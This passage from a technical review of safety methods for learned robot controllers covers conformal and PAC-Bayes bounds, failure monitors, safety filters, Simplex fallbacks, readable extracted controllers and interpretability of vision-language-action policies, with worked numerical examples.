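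Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general limit, which also covers conditions that drift during calibration:

loss of coverage ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Coverage is the probability that the bound holds. Each calibration run i has a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and dᵢ is the total-variation distance between the data as collected and the same data with run i and the new run swapped. If the runs are independent and each differs from the new one by 0.10, dᵢ can be as high as 0.19. With 99 equal weights, the formula guarantees only 76% coverage. This is below 85% because the formula doesn't assume that the calibration runs all came from the same conditions.

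For camera images, the distance between old and new pictures is usually impossible to estimate and may be misleading. Repainting a runway's centre line makes every picture differ from the old ones, so the distance could be 1 even if the network's errors hardly change. Barber and colleagues show that it is enough to compare the scores, which are single numbers. But an engineer can measure the new scores only by running the robot in the new conditions, and after 99 such runs it is simpler to calibrate again.

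### Reweighting and adapting

If conditions drift slowly, recent runs are the best guide to the next one, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests giving them more weight. Suppose 40 recent runs each differ from the next one by a distance of 0.02, and 59 older runs by 0.30. With equal weights, the formula guarantees 63% coverage. Cutting each older run's weight to 0.1 raises the guarantee to 85%. The engineer has to fix the weights before seeing the scores, and needs a good idea of which runs resemble the next one. In a test on records of Australian electricity use, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% coverage target for a long period, while Barber and colleagues' weighted version stayed close to it.

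A different method corrects for a known change in how often each condition occurs. If 80% of the calibration runs were on dry floors and 20% on wet ones, but the robot will now meet each half the time, every dry run gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and every wet run 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. This requires knowing the ratio of the new frequencies to the old ones, and the robot must behave on each type of floor as it did during calibration. The method can't correct for conditions that never appeared in calibration, such as oily floors.

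Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the accepted failure probability after every result and needs neither the ratio nor a guess about which runs are relevant. With a 5% target and a typical step size, each success raises the accepted probability by 0.0005, which tightens the bound slightly, and each miss lowers it by 0.0095, which widens the bound. The changes balance when one result in 20 is a miss. The method needs the true outcome after each prediction, and it controls only the long-run average, so several misses can come in a row just after conditions change. That is acceptable for forecasts of where a pedestrian will walk if the robot keeps enough distance to tolerate a wrong forecast, but the method is no use if each miss is a collision.

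### PAC-Bayes bounds

Conformal prediction needs fresh runs that played no part in training. PAC-Bayes theory, which Lindemann and colleagues discuss as an alternative, can use the training runs themselves as evidence. Before training, the engineer chooses a probability distribution P₀ over possible controllers. Training produces a new distribution P, and the robot uses a controller drawn from it. For N training environments, a standard form of the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

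true failure rate ≤ training failure rate + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training moved the distribution over controllers, and it penalizes fitting the training environments closely. Suppose the controllers fail in 5% of 1,000 training environments, with δ = 0.01. The bound on their failure rate in new environments is 15% if KL is 10 and 28% if KL is 100. Both bounds would hold if the true rate were 6%, so a PAC-Bayes bound can be correct and still be several times the true rate.

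Testing one finished controller in 1,000 fresh environments, with 50 failures, would give a limit of about 7% on the failure rate at the same confidence. A separate test is the better choice when extra environments are easy to generate, as in simulation. PAC-Bayes is more attractive when environments are hard to obtain and the engineer needs all of them for training. It also assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the old ones.

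### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

A monitor checks the controller during a run and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) presents a monitor for vision-language-action policies that needs no recorded failures. It measures how far the numbers in the policy's last layer are from their values on the training data, using the Mahalanobis distance. This distance accounts for how much each number normally varies, so a deviation of 0.5 counts for much more in a number that varies by 0.1 than in one that varies by 2. It also accounts for numbers that vary together.

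The monitor also checks whether the policy keeps changing its plan. A policy that plans 50 actions and carries out five before planning again produces two versions of the other 45. If the versions keep differing, the robot is probably about to fail. Seligmann and colleagues divide the difference by the robot's speed, because a centimetre of difference matters more in a slow, precise movement. They also average it over time so that a single change of plan doesn't trigger an alarm.

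The monitor was tested on six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each policy, using a score that rewards catching failures without false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect monitor. The monitor scored 1.00 for the policy X-VLA in a kitchen task but only 0.63 for π₀.₅ in a task with cups. Combining the two signals helped because neither was better on every task. For π₀.₅, changes of plan scored higher in a task with blocks (0.95 against 0.73), while unusual internal values scored higher in a drawer task (0.69 against 0.62).

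A learned policy can succeed on unfamiliar inputs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports a simulated test, first published in 2024, in which two mobile robots close a box. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that measured only the input's unfamiliarity raised an alarm in all of those successful runs. Three versions of a detector that compares successive plans raised an alarm in 3% to 15% of the successful runs and caught at least 93% of the failures.

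Agia's full system, Sentinel, adds a vision-language model that uses video to assess whether the task is progressing. On a real robot pushing a chair, it caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successes. With only 10 successes, one false alarm is compatible with a true rate above 40%. Alarms came 9.6 seconds into the run on average, but Agia designed Sentinel to detect failures as they happen rather than predict them, so this figure doesn't measure advance warning. Agia calibrated the plan-comparison threshold on ten successful runs, which by the rank rule can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11.

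### Alarms before the failure

*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to compute a failure score from a policy's internal values. It uses conformal prediction on successful runs to set the alarm threshold, which limits false alarms to a chosen share α of successful runs. This does not guarantee how many failures the monitor catches. *SAFECAST* (2026) explains that lowering α raises the threshold, so fewer successful runs trigger the alarm but more failures can go unnoticed. The guarantee also holds only if new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges that this is a problem for new tasks, since nobody has runs of them at calibration time.

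Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the problem in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They trained a similar network, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed run before the failure. They counted a failure as caught only if the alarm came by the time the mistake became apparent or a person would have taken over. The table gives averages over 14 splits of 218 simulated tasks into familiar and new ones, with the conformal threshold set in the usual way.

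| False-alarm target | False alarms, familiar tasks | Caught in time, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Caught in time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3% | 53.4% | 15.6% | 35.3% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 72.9% | 37.2% | 61.8% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 83.1% | 56.9% | 77.3% |

On familiar tasks, the false alarm rate stayed close to the target on average. On new tasks, it rose to almost double the target when the target was 20% or 30%. With a 20% target, a robot that would complete 200 new tasks in a day without help would stop needlessly about 74 times.

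Podolinsky and colleagues also used a stricter calibration that guarantees both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum detection rate, and returns no threshold if the data can't support both. With false alarms limited to 20%, it found a threshold in only seven of the 14 cases, and guaranteed that the monitor would catch at least 35% of failures in time. That is low for a safety case, but the engineer learns of this limitation before deployment.

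Results on a real arm were weaker. Across 399 runs of eight tasks, VLA-TuG scored 47.6 out of 100 for early detection on familiar tasks and 25.8 on new ones. A monitor that flagged runs at random as they started would score 20.

None of these figures measures how long before a failure the alarm came. An alarm a tenth of a second before the failure counts as in time, although no robot could respond that quickly. *FailureSpot* (2026) compares the average time of its alarms with the average time of failure, but those averages would match even if half the alarms came three seconds early and half came three seconds late. Engineers should ask what share of failures were flagged early enough for the robot to respond.

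The reliability of an alarm also depends on how often the robot fails. About 58% of the simulated runs were failures, and with the stricter calibration about 90% of alarms on familiar tasks were correct. If the robot failed in only 5% of runs, about 23% of alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates, and operators might start to ignore them.

### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action before it reaches the motors and changes only actions that would break a safety condition. Suppose a robot is 3 metres from a wall and must stay at least 1 metre away, which leaves 2 metres to spare. The filter limits the approach speed, in metres per second, to half the spare distance in metres, so the limit here is 1 metre per second. If the controller requests 2 metres per second, the filter reduces this to 1, but it leaves a request for 0.8 unchanged.

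The limit falls as the robot nears the wall, reaching 0.25 metres per second at 1.5 metres and zero at 1 metre. This is the barrier condition from earlier, with the spare distance as h and α = 0.5, so the robot can approach the 1-metre line but never cross it. For a machine with several controls, the filter usually solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted action closest to the requested one.

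The calculation assumes that the wall stands still and that the robot can change speed at once. If a person walks towards the robot at 0.5 metres per second, the filter has to subtract that from the speed limit. The robot must then stop when the spare distance falls to 1 metre, and back away if it gets any smaller. If the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and can brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs 4 metres to stop and will hit the wall if it is closer than that, whatever the filter does. A proof for the filter therefore has to account for the robot's braking limit and show that some permitted action exists in every state the filter allows.

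### A simple controller in reserve

In the Simplex arrangement, the learned controller runs the machine most of the time, and a switching rule hands control to a simple, verified fallback when necessary. For example, the one-number plant from the section on stability has next state 1.5x + u. The fallback is the clipped controller, which brings the plant back to the target from any state with |x| < 2. In normal operation, a learned network chooses u between −1 and 1.

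The switching rule calculates the next state that the network's action would produce. If x = 1 and the network outputs u = 0.3, the next state is 1.8, from which the fallback can still recover, so the rule accepts the action. If the network outputs 0.6, the next state would be 2.1, from which the fallback could not recover, so the fallback takes over immediately. A rule based only on the current state would have to allow for the worst possible action, and could leave the network in control only while |x| is below 0.67.

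The engineer has to prove that the fallback, starting from any state in its region, keeps the system inside that region and away from anything forbidden. The engineer also has to prove that every action the switching rule accepts leaves the system in the region at the next step, even with the largest disturbance and the longest switching delay. The fallback must still run on time if the network's computer crashes. The engineer doesn't have to prove anything about the network, so the network can be far too large to verify. The car's control envelope from the section on stability works as a switching rule of this kind.

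Corsi and colleagues' trial, described earlier, provides evidence from a physical robot, though their check replaces single actions and is closer to a filter than to full Simplex. If the check had made no difference and the true collision rate were the 27.8% seen without it, 18 runs in a row without a collision would happen about three times in a thousand, so the check almost certainly helped.

A robot can also respond by pausing and trying to correct the problem. When VLA-TuG predicted that a real arm would miss a toy mushroom, the system paused the policy, moved the wrist camera towards the mushroom and resumed the policy, which then grasped the mushroom. Podolinsky and colleagues present this as a demonstration and did not measure how often such corrections work.

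### How safeguards fail

An alarm can come too late to help. If a monitor gets new information every 0.4 seconds, a robot moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared can travel 0.65 metres before it stops. Sentinel's vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to answer, so Agia uses it only to detect failures that develop slowly, such as stalling.

The fallback can also take over outside the region where it works. In the example, the heavier load considered earlier shrinks this region to |x| < 1.67, but a switching rule designed for the lighter load would still accept a next state of 1.8. The fallback's proof needs to cover every load the robot may carry, as well as worn brakes and a low battery.

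A filter that receives wrong measurements enforces the wrong limit. If a sensor overstates the distance by 0.5 metres, the filter in the wall example stops the robot 0.5 metres from the wall instead of 1. The engineer can subtract an error allowance from each reading. With an allowance of 0.5 metres, a reading of 3 metres permits 0.75 metres per second instead of 1. But if the allowance comes from conformal prediction at 95%, the filter's guarantee is no stronger than 95%. Wan and colleagues point out that formal checks in general are only as good as their state estimates and their assumptions about the robot's motion. No allowance helps if the camera misses the obstacle altogether. This is a good reason to give the filter its own sensor, such as a laser scanner, because fog is likely to make both the filter and the policy fail if they share a camera.

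Finally, a robot may have no safe way to stop. A robot arm that freezes while pressing against someone keeps pressing, and a walking robot that stops in mid-stride falls over. Calling a person doesn't solve this, because the robot still needs something safe to do until the person responds. For a drone, the fallback has to be a landing, so the switching rule must trigger it while the battery can still carry the drone to a clear place to land.

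## Building or extracting a controller that people can read

The fallback controllers described above are short enough for an engineer to read, but the networks they back up are not. Engineers can sometimes make the main controller readable too, by extracting a rule from a trained network or by searching for a short program or formula. Compact networks are harder to read than such rules, and researchers can study the largest robot policies only by measuring and altering their internal values.

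### A tree for a plant with one number

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. For the earlier plant whose next state is 1.5x + u, this tree does almost the same job as the clipped controller:

- If x > 0.5, output −1.
- Otherwise, if x < −0.5, output +1.
- Otherwise, output 0.

The tree has five nodes: two tests and three actions. A reader can verify it by hand. When x is between 0.5 and 2, the next state is 1.5x − 1, which is always smaller than x and never below −0.25. The distance between x and 2 grows by half at each step, so x soon falls to 0.75 or less. From anywhere within 0.75 of zero, the next state is also within 0.75 of zero. The same reasoning applies when x is between −2 and −0.5, with the signs reversed.

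The tree is less precise than the clipped controller, under which x converges to zero. The tree lets x grow past 0.5 before pushing it back, so x keeps moving within the range.

### How VIPER extracts a tree

An engineer could record a network's actions and fit a tree to the recordings. But a tree that makes a small mistake can enter states that the recordings don't cover, as with any imitation learner. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this with VIPER, an algorithm that uses the network as a teacher:

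1. Run the network, and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Give each state a weight, and draw a training set in which states with large weights appear more often.
3. Fit a tree to that set.
4. Run the tree, record what the network would have done in each state the tree reached, add this to the data and return to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree. The weight of a state s is

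w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the future reward if the network acts from s onward, and Q(s, a) is the future reward if action a comes first and the network takes over afterwards. The weight is therefore the most reward that a single wrong action could lose.

Suppose the one-number plant is run for 20 steps, and the controller gets a point for each step that ends with |x| < 2. At x = 1.9, an output of +1 sends the state to 3.85, from which no controller can recover, so the weight is 20. At x = 0.1, even the worst output leads only to 1.15, which is recoverable, so the weight is zero. VIPER would train the tree only on states more than 0.67 from zero, where one wrong action can make recovery impossible.

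Without these weights, imitation can choose the wrong controller. Bastani and colleagues construct a problem in which one policy differs from the teacher in a single state and earns nothing, while another differs in almost every state and earns nearly the full reward. Weighting also produces smaller trees. To get a perfect score at the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while the same loop without weights needed 7,967.

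| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a pole upright on a moving cart | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 3 |
| Simplified Pong | 250 of 250 | 250 of 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 769 |
| Simulated running robot | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The running robot's tree lost only 4% of the reward, but its 9,757 nodes are too many for a person to read and understand. The Atari tree also needed an easier input than its teacher. The network played from the screen image, while the tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers.

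Later work found other limits. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that an extracted tree performs poorly when no tree approximates the network well. This can easily happen because each test in a tree usually compares one input with a fixed number. Such a tree needs many small tests to approximate a rule that relates two inputs, such as "brake when the distance is less than twice the speed". According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees also don't give the best available trade-off between size and performance.

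### What a tree makes easier to prove

For each of five game states, Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs could change before the Atari tree chose a different action. Each measurement took less than three seconds. For a network trained on the same task, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Today's network verifiers are much faster than Reluplex, so the gap in speed is probably smaller.

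The simplified Pong game is a better test because its equations are known. The researchers wanted to prove that the player never misses the ball. The 31-node tree had a perfect score in 50 test games, but the solver Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers found the part of the tree that produced the bad action and added one test at the top to override it. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each verification run took about five seconds.

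The original network did not fail from that starting point, so extraction introduced the fault. (The network might have failed from other starting points, but nobody could check.) An engineer therefore has to verify the tree itself and can't rely on a proof about the network.

The pole-balancing tree got a perfect score, but neither it nor its teacher was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. The researchers extracted another three-node tree, with a linear formula in each leaf, from a classical controller designed for stability. They then proved in 3.9 seconds that this tree was stable near the upright position, using a polynomial approximation of the plant.

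### Programs and formulas

A program can combine tests with arithmetic, so it can express some rules much more briefly than a tree. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, print an example for a simulated racing car:

- If the car is within 0.001 of the centre of the track, set the target engine speed to 0.44. Otherwise, set it to 0.40.
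- Output 3.97 × (the target minus the current engine speed) + 0.01 × (the sum of recent differences from the target) + 48.79 × (the fall in engine speed since the last reading).

The second line is a PID controller, a standard design that control engineers have used for decades. A reader can see that the output jumps by about 0.16 when the car crosses the 0.001 limit and ask whether such a narrow limit makes sense.

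Abhinav Verma and colleagues found programs of this kind in 2018 by searching for ones that imitated a trained network and then adjusting their constants. The programs drove more slowly than the networks. One took 61 seconds to drive an easy training track, against the network's 54, and 158 seconds to drive a harder track, against 109. Verification was quick, at least for simple properties. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a study of the same racing game, reports that Z3 proved a smoothness property of one program in 0.49 seconds.

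### Whether programs cope better with new conditions

Both racing studies reported that programs crashed less than networks on unfamiliar tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs did better because they drove more slowly. To test this, they halved the reward for speed and trained the networks again.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
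| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13 finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

The cautious networks finished most of the new tracks, so using a network did not make the earlier crashes inevitable. But speed alone doesn't explain the crashes, because on the first three tracks the programs were faster than the cautious networks and still finished every time. The table leaves out the cautious networks that never learned to complete their training track, 17 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 11 of 15 on Aalborg.

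A second comparison used tasks on a small grid, such as escaping a maze, then tested the same controllers on a 100-by-100 grid. Earlier networks received the whole grid as input and scored almost zero on the large one, while the programs received only the neighbouring cells. When Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited input, plus its own last action, it scored perfectly on four of the five large tasks, compared with two for the programs.

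In the third comparison, a car had to leave a parking space tighter than any in training. The programs were state machines with rules such as "drive forward and left until the car in front is too close, then reverse to the right". The programs' average success rate fell from 26% to 16%, and the networks' rate fell from 86% to 18%. Two of the 30 programs solved every test case, but none of the 15 networks did.

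Much of the programs' reported advantage therefore came from using fewer inputs and driving more cautiously, which engineers can also make a network do. Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to do better on tasks that need an organised memory. In a maze with few walls, an automated search produced a standard path-finding program that worked at any maze size, while a network with memory scored about 0.1 out of 1. However, the program relies on jumping between distant cells, which a robot can't do.

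### A readable formula with bad trajectories

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, tested short formulas on a pendulum that a weak motor must swing upright and hold there. One formula came from earlier work:

u = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω)/cos θ + 0.27,

where θ is the angle from upright and ω the speed of rotation. Over 100 runs it scored −150 on average, where zero would be perfect. A deep network scored −149.

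Cyranka and colleagues then changed the simulator's numerical method for calculating motion but kept the time step the same. The network's average improved slightly to −138, but the formula's fell to −703. In some runs, the pendulum repeated the same cycle forever instead of settling upright.

To prove that such a cycle is not a rounding error, they wrote it as a list of states, each following from the one before and the last leading back to the first. They then used a calculation with guaranteed error bounds to show that an exact cycle exists very close to the simulated one. They proved that cycles exist with both numerical methods at time steps of 0.01 seconds and shorter, whereas training used 0.05 seconds. Shorter steps simulate the pendulum more accurately and let the controller act more often, so the formula's good score seems to have depended on the coarse simulator.

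The researchers also extracted formulas from their own network. A formula fitted to the network's actions scored only −1,061 until they tuned its constants on whole runs. One tuned version was

u = −[(1.30ω + 4.18 sin θ) cos θ + 0.36 sin θ]/0.52.

The formula scored −207 on average, and it had a proven cycle even in the simulator used for training. A reader can see another fault in the formula itself. When the pendulum hangs straight down and still, sin θ and ω are both zero, so the motor does nothing and the pendulum stays there. Each step in that position adds a penalty of π², or about 9.87. A search for the worst run of the tuned formulas found one with a total penalty of 9,870 over 1,000 steps, which matches that penalty at every step. Reading the formula doesn't reveal the cycles, though, because they depend on how the formula and the pendulum interact over many steps.

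Cyranka and colleagues suggest that controllers with more parameters are more robust. The pendulum results fit this, since a network with ten neurons was generally more robust than the formulas and less robust than the deep network. The results for a second task, swinging up a pole on a cart, are mixed. The deep network had the best averages, but its worst run with a halved time step and one of the numerical methods was far worse than the formula's. A network with 25 neurons had the worst run of all. Two tasks and a handful of controllers are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that engineers need to verify a readable controller as thoroughly as any other.

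### Compact and liquid networks

In 2020 Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues presented neural circuit policies, networks with sparse wiring modelled on the nervous system of a small worm. Their lane-keeping controller had 19 control neurons and 253 connections. The neurons are "liquid", which means that the speed at which they respond depends on their inputs. In a common form of the equation, a neuron's value x changes as

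ẋ = −(1/τ + f)x + fA,

where τ and A are learned constants and f is calculated from the neuron's inputs. If τ is 1 second and f is 0, x decays towards zero with a time constant of 1 second. If f rises to 4, x moves towards 0.8A with a time constant of 0.2 seconds.

A person can plot the activity of all 19 control neurons during a drive and see which ones respond to a bend. But predicting the steering angle would mean solving 19 connected equations, so the network isn't interpretable in the sense used here. The control neurons also depend on a separate image network, which turns the camera picture into the 32 numbers they receive. Having only 19 control neurons should make verification easier, but someone would still have to specify all the pictures the camera might take.

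The best-known evidence on distribution shift comes from drone flights that Makram Chahine and colleagues reported in 2023. They trained networks on human demonstrations of flying to a target, then tested them in surroundings that looked very different. Liquid networks performed better than the other designs tested. In 2024 Alex Quach and colleagues, from the same research group, trained liquid networks on photorealistic simulated scenes and transferred them to real drones. These results support liquid networks as a candidate for camera-based flight, but they don't show that readability caused the robustness, because the network that processes the images is as opaque as any other.

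### Looking inside a large policy

Vision-language-action policies are far too large to replace with a short formula or a decision tree extracted by VIPER, so researchers try to find out what the policies' internal values represent. The simplest tool is a probe, usually a linear formula trained to predict something, such as a cup's position, from those values.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a policy but not that the policy uses it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found that probes could identify the type of instruction with more than 99% accuracy in all five vision-language-action policies they studied. But when the researchers told one of these policies, π₀.₅, not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. With an empty instruction, it succeeded in 32% of runs on tasks where the scene made the goal fairly clear and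 6% on tasks where it didn't. With the correct instruction, it succeeded in more than 90% of runs on both kinds of task.

Another tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a long list of internal values as a sum of a few "features":

internal values ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m.

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. Grant and colleagues allowed only 64 of the f's to be nonzero at a time, out of a set four or eight times as large as the original list. A researcher then looks at when a feature is active and names it, for example "gripper closing". *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses features to compare different kinds of robot model, because probes alone don't provide a common set of features. It classifies the features partly by how many runs they appear in, how often they switch on and how long they stay active.

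Each name is only a guess until someone tests it. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recommends doing this by changing the feature and observing the effect. Grant and colleagues showed why testing matters by replacing the internal values of π₀.₅ with an autoencoder's reconstruction. With the first autoencoder, the robot succeeded in 81% of runs. A second autoencoder averaged over the 50 actions in each planned chunk, and success fell to 3%, even though it reproduced more than 95% of the variation in the averaged values. The averaging had removed the differences between reaching for an object, handling it and finishing the task. Removing a single feature often had no effect, probably because the same information is spread over several features.

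### Steering and replaying internal values

Steering means changing internal values while the robot runs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues looked for neurons associated with words such as "fast" and "slow", and fixed groups of 10 or 20 of them at a high value. In simulation, the "fast" groups made OpenVLA's arm move 28% further on average than the "slow" groups. The effect ranged from almost nothing to 149% across settings.

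In tests with a real arm, activating "low" neurons produced the lowest movements and activating "slow" neurons the slowest, but activating "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference. Each condition had only ten runs. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered policy's actions, and the researchers compared these with those the steered versions would have chosen. The test therefore doesn't show how a steered arm would behave in closed loop. Häon and colleagues also warn that a group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can change between models and tasks.

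Grant and colleagues made a much larger change by recording a policy's internal values during one task and inserting them while the policy attempted another. They then measured how often its actions looked more like those of the recorded task, which would happen about 50% of the time by chance.

| Policy | Actions closer to the recorded task | Success at the requested task |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0% |
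| π₀.₅ | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0% |

These figures exclude moments when the actions resembled both tasks about equally, which was 60% of the time for X-VLA. On a real arm, π₀.₅ followed the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers then moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 runs and grasped whatever was there, or nothing.

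Grant and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that the policies fail when objects move because they run motor programs tied to fixed positions. For π₀.₅, they replaced values in the last two of the 18 layers that produce the actions. The policy has probably already worked out where to move by then, so the inserted values should reproduce the old movement. Without them, the same policy went to the object's new position. The experiment shows that the late layers represent a place to move to more than an object to pick up, which is useful for investigating failures. Stronger evidence that policies rely on memorised positions comes from tests of unaltered policies, which reached for an object's usual training position after testers had moved the object.

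None of these methods produces a rule that a person could use to predict the arm's next movement. They can help an engineer choose what to test, for example by showing that a policy may ignore the word "not".

### Measuring how readable a controller is

Size is the simplest measure of a controller's readability, but it can mislead. A person can work out one action from a large tree by following a single branch and still not know what the tree does elsewhere. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls VIPER's large trees explainable but not interpretable, because people cannot do the calculation themselves. Counting the steps needed to work out one action is a more direct measure.

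| Controller | Work needed for one action |
|---|---|
| Five-node tree | One or two comparisons |
| Atari Pong tree, 769 nodes | At least nine comparisons on the longest branch |
| First pendulum formula | A sine, a cosine and seven steps of arithmetic |
| Network with four inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and two outputs | 4,480 multiplications, plus additions |

The best test of whether people can read a controller is to show them a situation and ask what the controller will do. The tester can record how often they are right and how long they take. For a robot, the tester should also ask where the robot will be several seconds later, because the cycles produced by the pendulum formula are hard to predict even though the formula is easy to evaluate once.

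The best-known user studies concern predictions and sets of rules, not robot controllers. Isaac Lage and colleagues found in 2019 that people took longer to apply more complex rules, and that newly defined intermediate concepts slowed them more than extra length did. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model. Those who could see how a model with few inputs worked were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

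An operator who can predict what a controller will do may therefore still fail to notice its errors. Researchers also often call controllers readable without testing whether people can predict their behavior. Rajabpour and colleagues, for example, describe programs as intuitively more interpretable than neural networks, but they did not ask anyone to predict what the programs would do.

### Choosing between a readable controller and an explained one

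A readable controller is worth trying first when its inputs are a few named quantities, such as distance and speed. The engineer can extract trees or formulas of increasing size, measure each one's performance in closed loop, and stop at the first that meets the requirement. A tree with thousands of nodes may still be easier to verify than the network, but it no longer counts as readable.

How much lower performance matters depends on the job. A racing program that takes 45% longer per lap would be useless in a race, but the same delay might be acceptable for a warehouse robot. It also matters who will read the rule. An engineer who repairs faults benefits from a tree because one added test can fix a specific failure, as in Pong. An operator who only needs to know when to intervene may benefit more from a reliable alarm.

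No readable controller currently performs nearly as well as a policy that works from camera images and written instructions. An engineer who needs such a policy therefore has to use an opaque controller, and should accept an explanation of its behaviour only if changing the supposed cause changes the action as predicted. Even then, the explanation is only a guide for testing, and the safeguards have to work without it.

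Many systems can combine the two, as TaxiNet does with its opaque vision network and readable one-line steering rule.

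## Whether proof needs interpretability beside it

The runway proofs cover both TaxiNet's opaque vision network and its readable steering rule, which raises the question of what interpretability adds once someone has proved a controller safe. Manganaris and colleagues write that robots working alongside people need policies that are more interpretable, more robust and more faithful to their specifications. Making a controller interpretable takes a lot of work, so it matters whether interpretability does anything that proofs, tests and safeguards can't.

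### Why some researchers want both

A proof shows only that a controller meets its specification, and the specification may leave out something people want. Manganaris and colleagues point out that asking a system to behave "as desired" is ambiguous, and Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argued in 2017 that the need for interpretability comes from goals that people can't fully write down. Someone who reads the controller may notice a fault that nobody thought to forbid. For example, the tuned pendulum formula shows that the motor does nothing when the pendulum hangs still. A proof that the pendulum never swings too fast would not reveal this, since a motionless pendulum satisfies the speed limit.

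A counterexample shows that a controller fails, but not why. Marzari's *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* describes a mobile robot that steers by laser scanner and usually reaches its target. A verifier found a scanner reading that makes the robot move back and forth endlessly. With an extra obstacle nearby, the reading changed and the robot got out of the loop. Neither result shows what in the network causes the loop, so an engineer can't tell whether retraining on that one reading would fix it.

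A proof also establishes nothing about conditions it doesn't cover. For the plant whose next state is 1.5x + u, a proof for |x| < 1.8 doesn't show whether the controller recovers from a start at 1.9. But anyone who can read the clipped controller can work out that it does. In a related result, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, a learner can predict an expert's actions after any outside change to the inputs only if it has identified which inputs the expert responds to.

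Finally, people have to reconstruct a robot's decisions after an accident. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can find out how and why a robot caused harm.

### A car that learned from its own brake light

De Haan and colleagues use a driving example to show the danger of causal confusion, in which a network mistakes an effect of the expert's action for its cause. A network learns to drive by imitation from pictures that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It can match the recorded driver by braking when the light is on and ignoring the road. A second network, trained on the same pictures with the dashboard covered, has to rely on the road and drives well.

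The car is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues measured the same effect in three Atari games and two control tasks. They printed the player's previous action as a small number on the game screens and added the previous action to the inputs of the control tasks. Networks with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as networks without it, or never caught up. In Pong, the network given the number predicted unseen demonstrations more accurately but played worse.

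They also cite driving results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks in a realistic video game. One network also received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied so widely that they would be weak evidence alone, but the network with less information did better on all three driving measures. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to causal confusion, which is plausible because past positions reveal what the driver was just doing.

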